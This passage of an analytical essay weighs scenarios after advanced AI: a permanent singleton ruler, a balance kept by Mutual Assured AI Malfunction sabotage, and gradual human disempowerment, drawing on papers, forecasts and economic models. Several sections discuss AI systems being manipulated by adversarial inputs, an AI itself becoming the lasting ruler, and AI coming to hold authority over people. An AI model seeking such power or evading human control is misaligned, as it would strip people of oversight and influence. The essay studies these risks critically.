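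The second objection is that invention may never finish. The online note *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues that minds will never naturally reach a point where they have worked everything out, because how to think better is itself an endless problem. Mathematics shows no sign of running out of interesting questions. If the note is right, a ruler can't wait for new technology to stop causing trouble. But the note accepts that thinking could be stopped, or could slow down after a burst of growth. A singleton might ban further thinking, but it would have to keep enforcing the ban. If it imposed the ban too early, it might never learn how to leave Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

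The third objection is that alignment may not be reliable enough. Alignment methods were still imperfect in late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI systems with clever inputs. A system can therefore behave well in all its developers' tests and still behave badly when somebody sets out to trick it. A permanent institution would face an enormous number of new situations, and some people would have a strong motive to create situations that made its AI systems fail.

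If alignment is unreliable, people are less likely to choose the lasting ruler, but an AI system could become that ruler instead. Rendall and colleagues warn of this outcome, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is more likely than a return to normal if alignment fails. Such a ruler might not stay in power either, because it would have to keep its copies and successors loyal, which is much the same problem its makers failed to solve.

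### A balance based on sabotage

Most people who want to avoid a singleton hope that several powers will keep each other in check. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. Each country would expect this and therefore not try.

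The scheme depends on five premises:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons.
2. Rival governments understand this and would rather act than wait.
3. They can tell when a project is becoming dangerous, and early enough to respond.
4. They can do enough damage to stop it or hold it back.
5. Sabotage will not lead to a wider war that leaves everyone worse off.

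The fourth premise has some support. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and only a few suppliers make the most advanced equipment. A country could begin with secret sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and only then use missiles, giving its rival several chances to back down.

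Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country has to act before its rival succeeds because afterwards it may be too late, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country that can strike back can wait.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why an AI race might be less stable. For nuclear weapons, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attack. A first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

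V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

An attack becomes less attractive as it becomes less likely to succeed and as nuclear war becomes more destructive. If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has an even chance of working, attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 102. If the enemy hides its missiles so well that the chance falls to 10%, the threshold rises to 910. If nuclear war also becomes ten times as destructive, raising D to 1,000, the threshold rises to 9,010.

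In the paper's model of an AI race, D has no effect on the threshold. A country that holds back suffers the same disaster as everyone else if its rival builds a dangerous system, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to wait. This assumes that one country's restraint does not make disaster less likely, which would be wrong if the rival slowed down too. MAIM is partly an attempt to change this calculation, because a country that can sabotage its rival can avoid being overtaken without racing.

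### Detection, red lines and speed

Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to judge progress, because better algorithms can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built far more cheaply than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it surprised them. A spy agency that misses a rival's progress lets that rival win. It could also see a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing and wrongly conclude that a rival is racing to superintelligence, which could start a war.

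Hendrycks has suggested a red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed, at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development, objects that there is no clear moment when AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, but a rival might accept them only under threat of sabotage, and that threat works best when the line is already easy to monitor. MIRI would rather set limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or on how much computing power a country gathers in one place.

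*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the companies' security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for foreign governments to see what was happening and interfere. Security would be hard to keep at that level for long, especially as companies have good commercial reasons to improve it.

If AI research accelerated so much that a decisive advance took weeks, a rival might learn of it too late to respond. Leaders might also have less time to make decisions in a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the world changes ten times as fast and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

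Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In the war games that the MIRI article describes, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped them. There were only a handful of these exercises, so they are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

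Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

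Their first point is a good one, since governments may try to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes down rules for it. But it supports MAIM as an improvement on an uncontrolled race, not as a stable arrangement. Even if MAIM works, it is not a prediction of a final state. Hendrycks and Khoja say it should hold "for some years" until countries can agree on something easier to verify. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making AI easier to build.

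### What could make a balance last

A lasting balance needs something to follow MAIM. MacAskill suggests two possibilities. In the first, countries sign a treaty and build their military and police AI systems to obey it. A government could no longer sign a treaty and later break it, because its own army would enforce it. Each side would have to inspect the other's systems and understand them well enough to be sure they would obey the treaty.

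The second is a lasting advantage for defence over attack. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way past them. MacAskill thinks space settlement might make the advantage permanent, if star systems are easy to defend. Each group could then keep the star systems it held at the start, so the first division of space would largely decide who had power from then on.

If invention never ends, it would threaten this kind of balance more than it would a singleton. A single ruler could forbid dangerous research everywhere, but rival powers can do so only if they all agree and can check on each other. A power can also collapse from within while its defences are intact, as the Soviet Union did, ending the two-power order that Kenneth Waltz had expected to last through the twentieth century.

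### How long a lead lasts

Both claims depend on how soon other countries catch up with the leader. A long lead makes a singleton more likely than a balance of powers.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary widely:

- By the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has been as short as 4 months and as long as 14.
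- A US government centre found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched an American model released eight months earlier, and that the gap was growing. The Decoder reports that independent measurements show it roughly constant.
- Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 says the gap has "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports from it that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and that the two countries had exchanged the lead several times since early 2025.
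- In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on one independent index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Two models can be months apart in development and still score similarly on a test that is easy for both. But an American model has led Epoch's index continuously since 2023, which is consistent with the lead having changed hands only if the tests measure different things.

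Companies also have short leads. Epoch found that since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones. These comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any stronger model that a company keeps for its own use.

A lead of a few months may be more useful for conquering the world if AI takes over AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when this happens, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point seven months later, the leader has made 70 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the technical gap has grown from seven months of work to nearly six years.

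Nobody knows whether such a gap would be decisive. The United States did not gain control over the Soviet Union when it alone had atomic bombs, although it had few of them for much of that time. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Others think spies would steal any breakthrough before it made much difference.

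Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could both believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. That makes a short lead less reassuring, because peace depends on what governments believe about the gap.

### The six questions applied to both claims

The questions drawn from earlier failed predictions give different results for the two claims.

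| Question | One lasting ruler | A lasting balance |
|---|---|---|
| Which variable settles? | Who rules, or which values the ruler enforces | How many powers there are, or how much each one holds |
| What closes each exit route? | Loyal AI, copies of it everywhere and control of weapons | Sabotage at first, then treaties or strong defences |
| Who would gain by leaving? | Many subjects, who could not, and perhaps the ruler | Any power that thought it could win |
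| What could later technology do? | Little, if the ruler controls research | Help attackers, or make a secret project easier |
| Which other outcomes are possible? | A dominant power that later falls | A balance that ends in one ruler |
| What would count against the claim? | Rivals keep up even after AI takes over AI research | One country gets years ahead, or hides a major project |

Power and values need not last together. A ruler could stay in power for a million years and change its values many times, or hand power to others who keep the same values. MacAskill cares mostly about values. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" in terms of power, and requires a country to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Anyone who says that the first country to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage has therefore already assumed that its dominance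 will last.

The online post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists only three stable outcomes, which are one dominant nation, several powers, or a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. Its author gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for dominance and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 17% for one dominant nation. The same method gives 25% for several powers and leaves 58% for catastrophe. The list omits a series of dominant powers that each fall in turn. The author thinks this is implausible because the first would use its advantage to secure its future, but many past empires tried that and failed. The post also counts a balance as stable if it lasts until 2100, which is much weaker than permanence.

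The case for a singleton is weakest in explaining how one would arise, since no country or company has kept a long lead in AI so far. There is a better argument that a singleton would last, but it depends on AI alignment that nobody has yet achieved. The case for a balance of powers is stronger on how it would arise, since several powers already exist and are close together in AI. But the best-known plan for preserving that balance is temporary, and each power would gain by escaping the plan if it could.

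This difference favours a singleton in the very long run. If a balance has even a small constant chance each year of turning into a singleton that never ends, it will eventually do so, by the same arithmetic of entry and exit rates that applied to monarchies and republics. A supporter of lasting balance has to show either that this chance falls quickly towards zero, which strong defences might achieve, or that singletons end too.

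### What forecasters expect

In November 2023, Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, put this choice to the public in the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton*. By early 2025, 54 people had answered, and their combined estimate of the probability of a singleton was 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%. In November 2025 the estimate was 33%, with 59 forecasters.

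The fall from 50% to 33% is weak evidence that a singleton has become less likely. Only five more people had taken part, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few people could have moved the estimate. The question won't be settled until 2050, so forecasters will get no feedback for decades and have little reason to keep their answers up to date. Judges may also struggle to tell whether a singleton exists, for example if one country is much stronger than the rest but has never had to prove it.

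Small differences in the question can also matter a great deal. In October 2024, 32 forecasters gave a 7% chance in Metaculus' *will a single AI company dominate the world economy?*, which concerns the situation five years after human-level AI. This outcome is narrower than a singleton, which a government or an alliance could also form. The singleton question, in turn, requires much less than one lasting ruler, because a singleton that existed in 2050 and collapsed in 2060 could still make "yes" the correct answer.

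## Permanent human irrelevance after AI

Forecasts that AI will make people irrelevant often combine three claims: wages will fall towards zero, people will lose political influence, and both changes will be permanent. Only the third claim predicts a final state.

Wages and political influence don't have to fall together. Pensioners in most democracies earn no wages but have a lot of influence because they vote. Migrant workers in the Gulf states earn wages but have almost no say in government. A lack of influence can also be temporary, as it was for the families of Britain's handloom weavers, who later got the vote.

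### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known case for a permanent loss of human influence. No AI system seizes power in their scenario. Firms, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another, because AI does each of them better or more cheaply. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
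2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others.
6. If the systems drift far enough from what people want, humans will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

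Most of the argument depends on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A café sells coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

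Governments need people to pay taxes, work as officials and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can give its citizens less attention. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has none left. That limit would disappear if AI systems could sustain an ideology without human followers.

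People might foresee this and still fail to stop it. A firm that has a person approve every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying. Solving one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone, people rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

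Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of human irrelevance. In the mild one, people live comfortably but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food.

The evidence that people's influence depends on their being needed is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway's voters, like pensioners elsewhere, benefit from institutions that developed when the state needed most of its citizens. These cases show that influence can outlast the need for people by decades, but not that it can do so permanently.

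One objection is that if AI systems do what their owners tell them, the result would be rule by a few rich people rather than human irrelevance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would push owners to delegate real authority, because an owner who keeps overruling a faster and better-informed system loses money. They also cite a historical argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landowners, for example, were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to industrialists.

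### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues write that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent". Their main reason is that people would lose the tools they have used to regain influence in the past. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a revolt is likely to fail if AI systems protect the government.

This is a good reason to expect that influence would be hard to regain, but it doesn't make recovery impossible. War or technical failure could break down an order run by AI systems and give people a chance to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

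*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to permanent disempowerment into steps that each need separate evidence. People first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful control, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. Someone who lets an accountant handle their taxes has taken only the first step, because they can still sack the accountant. Plenty of evidence already shows that people delegate tasks to AI, but it is weak evidence on whether they would lose the power to reverse that decision.

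A few writers give timelines. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, warns of a "stable equilibrium of human irrelevance". In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions decay past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to challenge AI decisions. But Sahoo built the causes of decline into the simulation, so it is very weak evidence that they will operate in the real world. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch thinks this would most likely start in the 2030s and that the last people would die in the 2040s, which is specific enough to score.

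### Wages when AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. Restrepo assumes that people learn how to do all valuable work with computers and that the world's computing power grows without limit.

In the model, the economy can keep growing only if more "bottleneck" work gets done, such as producing food and energy. The remaining work is "supplementary" and might include hospitality, live performance and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics. If only people could farm, a fixed number of farmers would eventually hold back the whole economy. So as compute becomes plentiful, it becomes worthwhile to use some of it for farming and every other bottleneck. People may still do this work too, but growth no longer depends on them.

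From then on, a worker who does bottleneck work is worth as much as the compute needed to replace them. Suppose a country has 100 workers, replacing each one takes one unit of compute, and each unit produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |
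| 999,900 | $50 billion | $50,000 | 0.01% |

Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages don't fall. People who do supplementary work also earn a positive wage, though less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs.

Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to an island and produced everything without AI, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, they would therefore stay on the mainland only if they earned at least as much there.

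The island argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the islanders would have to bid for it against AI businesses. The severe version of disempowerment could then happen despite Restrepo's result. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose heavily. If a lack of better software is holding automation back, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people could do.

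Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. Wages could therefore fall from their present level and still be higher than they would be with no automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

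How soon the workers' share would become tiny depends on computing power. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain does 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second and all the world's computers do about 10<sup>21</sup>, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months. If the world total grew that fast, it would match humanity's brains in 8 to 12 years. Thompson and colleagues think growth could be much slower, because chips are approaching physical limits. These are rough estimates, since an AI system might need more or less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

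Other economists get different results by changing one assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical work can never be automated. If that work accounts for 30% of the value of output, workers keep 30% of income however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces, because unchecked work can look valuable without being so. Both results depend on AI being unable to learn the remaining task, whereas Restrepo assumes that it eventually learns every task.

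### Who would own the machines

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider who those owners would be.

One argument for permanent human irrelevance starts from capital's current dependence on human workers. A carpenter with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as people accumulate hammers, each one earns less and carpenters become more valuable. On this account, that effect has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. If robots could swing the hammers, more capital would no longer need more workers, and capital's share could rise towards 100%.

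Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. Many families' main asset is a house, which would earn little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, while the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

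Inequality could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and get better returns. If two families start with the same fortune and reinvest everything, but one earns 7% a year and the other 5%, the first will be nearly seven times as rich as the second after 100 years and about 44 times as rich after 200. In the past, wars and spendthrift heirs broke up large fortunes, but Trammell and Patel think AI might make the world more stable and let people control what happens to their wealth after they die.

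The forecast depends on property rights surviving an enormous upheaval and on governments not taxing the fortunes away. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that it also assumes the world can still support humanity. Even if all these assumptions held, most people would be irrelevant but humanity as a whole would not, because a few people would own almost everything.

### Redistribution as a choice

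Trammell and Patel claim that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates these two claims. A reader can accept the first without the second, because governments have other ways to share income.

Growiec and colleagues survey many policies, including taxes on robots, land and computing power. They expect the most lasting results from giving everyone a share of the capital or an income funded by taxes on capital. A tax on wages would raise less as wages became a smaller part of the economy.

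The cost could be small compared with what AI produces. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving workers "a small sliver" of the extra output. In the imaginary country with 9,900 units of compute, a tax of about 1% on the income from compute would raise enough to double every worker's income.

However, a country can only tax what falls within its jurisdiction. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that control their own resources. A country without AI companies might therefore need help from the countries that have them.

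Kulveit and colleagues' objection about dependence on the state still applies, because a law that pays everyone an income doesn't guarantee that they can stop a later government from repealing it. Shares in the capital might be safer than a monthly payment if they carried voting rights in the companies and if courts protected them. So redistribution is a strong answer to the prediction that most people will be poor, but a weaker one to the prediction that they will lose political influence.

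### Backlash and slow change

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that society is unlikely to slide smoothly into disempowerment, because people will resist. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that worsen the decline but hardly any that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, as did farm workers in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

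The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to alter how AI develops. For example, voters' fears might lead a government to ban the most advanced systems before they exist. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

Conflict would not always restore human influence. The British authorities suppressed the machine-breakers of 1811–12, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that people might still lose control permanently. Protesters have a much better chance of succeeding while governments still rely on human police and companies on human staff.

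In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and a more resilient society. Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computers for decades at some image-analysis tasks that computers can already do.

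Slow change gives people time to respond, but it doesn't determine where the change ends. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately describe a gradual decline, which may be harder to stop than a sudden one because no single step seems worth resisting.

### Jobs so far

In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues called AI's economic effects "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. But they also cited research finding that AI development lowers workers' share of income across European regions.

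The clearest employment data are from 2025. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall in employment.

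AI may already be making it harder to start some careers, but it had not caused mass unemployment by the time of the two studies. Both studies measured weaker AI than exists now, and neither provides much evidence about a world in which AI can do every job.

### The search for a good stable state

Since July 2025, researchers have held workshops on whether any good outcome would be stable once AI can do everything people do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped organise the first. He said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

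Two of the talks addressed whether competition makes a bad outcome inevitable. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition between states sometimes forces them to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a mathematical model in which states can settle into an equilibrium that protects citizens' welfare if only two of them compete. His result shows that competition need not hurt citizens, but a world of two states is a special case.

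Participants at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025 had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the problem, but they reached no accepted answer either. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of a third meeting in May 2026, still listed as an open question whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that don't help anyone compete. A planned talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano was called "A typical, reasonably-good future".

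The lack of an accepted answer is only weak evidence that no good stable state exists, because few people have worked on the question. Duvenaud also wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses. Even prominent thinkers can miss a possible outcome, as Bertrand Russell did when he overlooked the possibility of a long nuclear standoff.

### Irrelevance compared with earlier forecasts

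The claim that AI will make humans permanently irrelevant is better argued than the Triple Revolution committee's 1964 forecast, which blamed computers for the effects of a weak economy. An AI system that could learn any job could also learn the new jobs that displaced workers used to move into, as Wassily Leontief feared. Leontief compared workers to horses replaced by tractors. Unlike horses, people have political power, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how they might lose that too.

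But the claim repeats some old mistakes. Restrepo's result requires computing power to grow without limit, and Trammell and Patel's requires a long period without the shocks that used to break up fortunes. Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate the people who stand to lose, as Marx did when he overlooked how much workers could gain within capitalism.

The prediction that people will permanently lose influence to AI is unclear, because "influence" could mean workers' share of income, the share of important decisions that people make, or voters' ability to remove a government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of output, but they give no threshold at which people would count as disempowered.

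People would lose the proposed ways of regaining influence only if AI replaced both workers and soldiers. Even then, courts, treaties and the remaining human owners could help them regain it, and anyone predicting permanent irrelevance has to explain why they wouldn't. Later technology might restore some of people's influence through AI representatives that bargain on their behalf, or it might make human supervision hopeless through faster AI systems.

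Almost everyone might gain if all countries restored human control together, even if any country that did so alone would fall behind. Countries sometimes manage to cooperate in such situations. In 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each could have saved money by letting the others act. An agreement to limit AI would be much harder to reach, because far more money and military power would be at stake.

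Other outcomes are also possible, such as rule by a few AI owners, or a world where people stay in charge in only some countries. The best evidence against permanent human irrelevance would be a country where AI did nearly all the work for several decades and voters could still replace the government and change who received the income.
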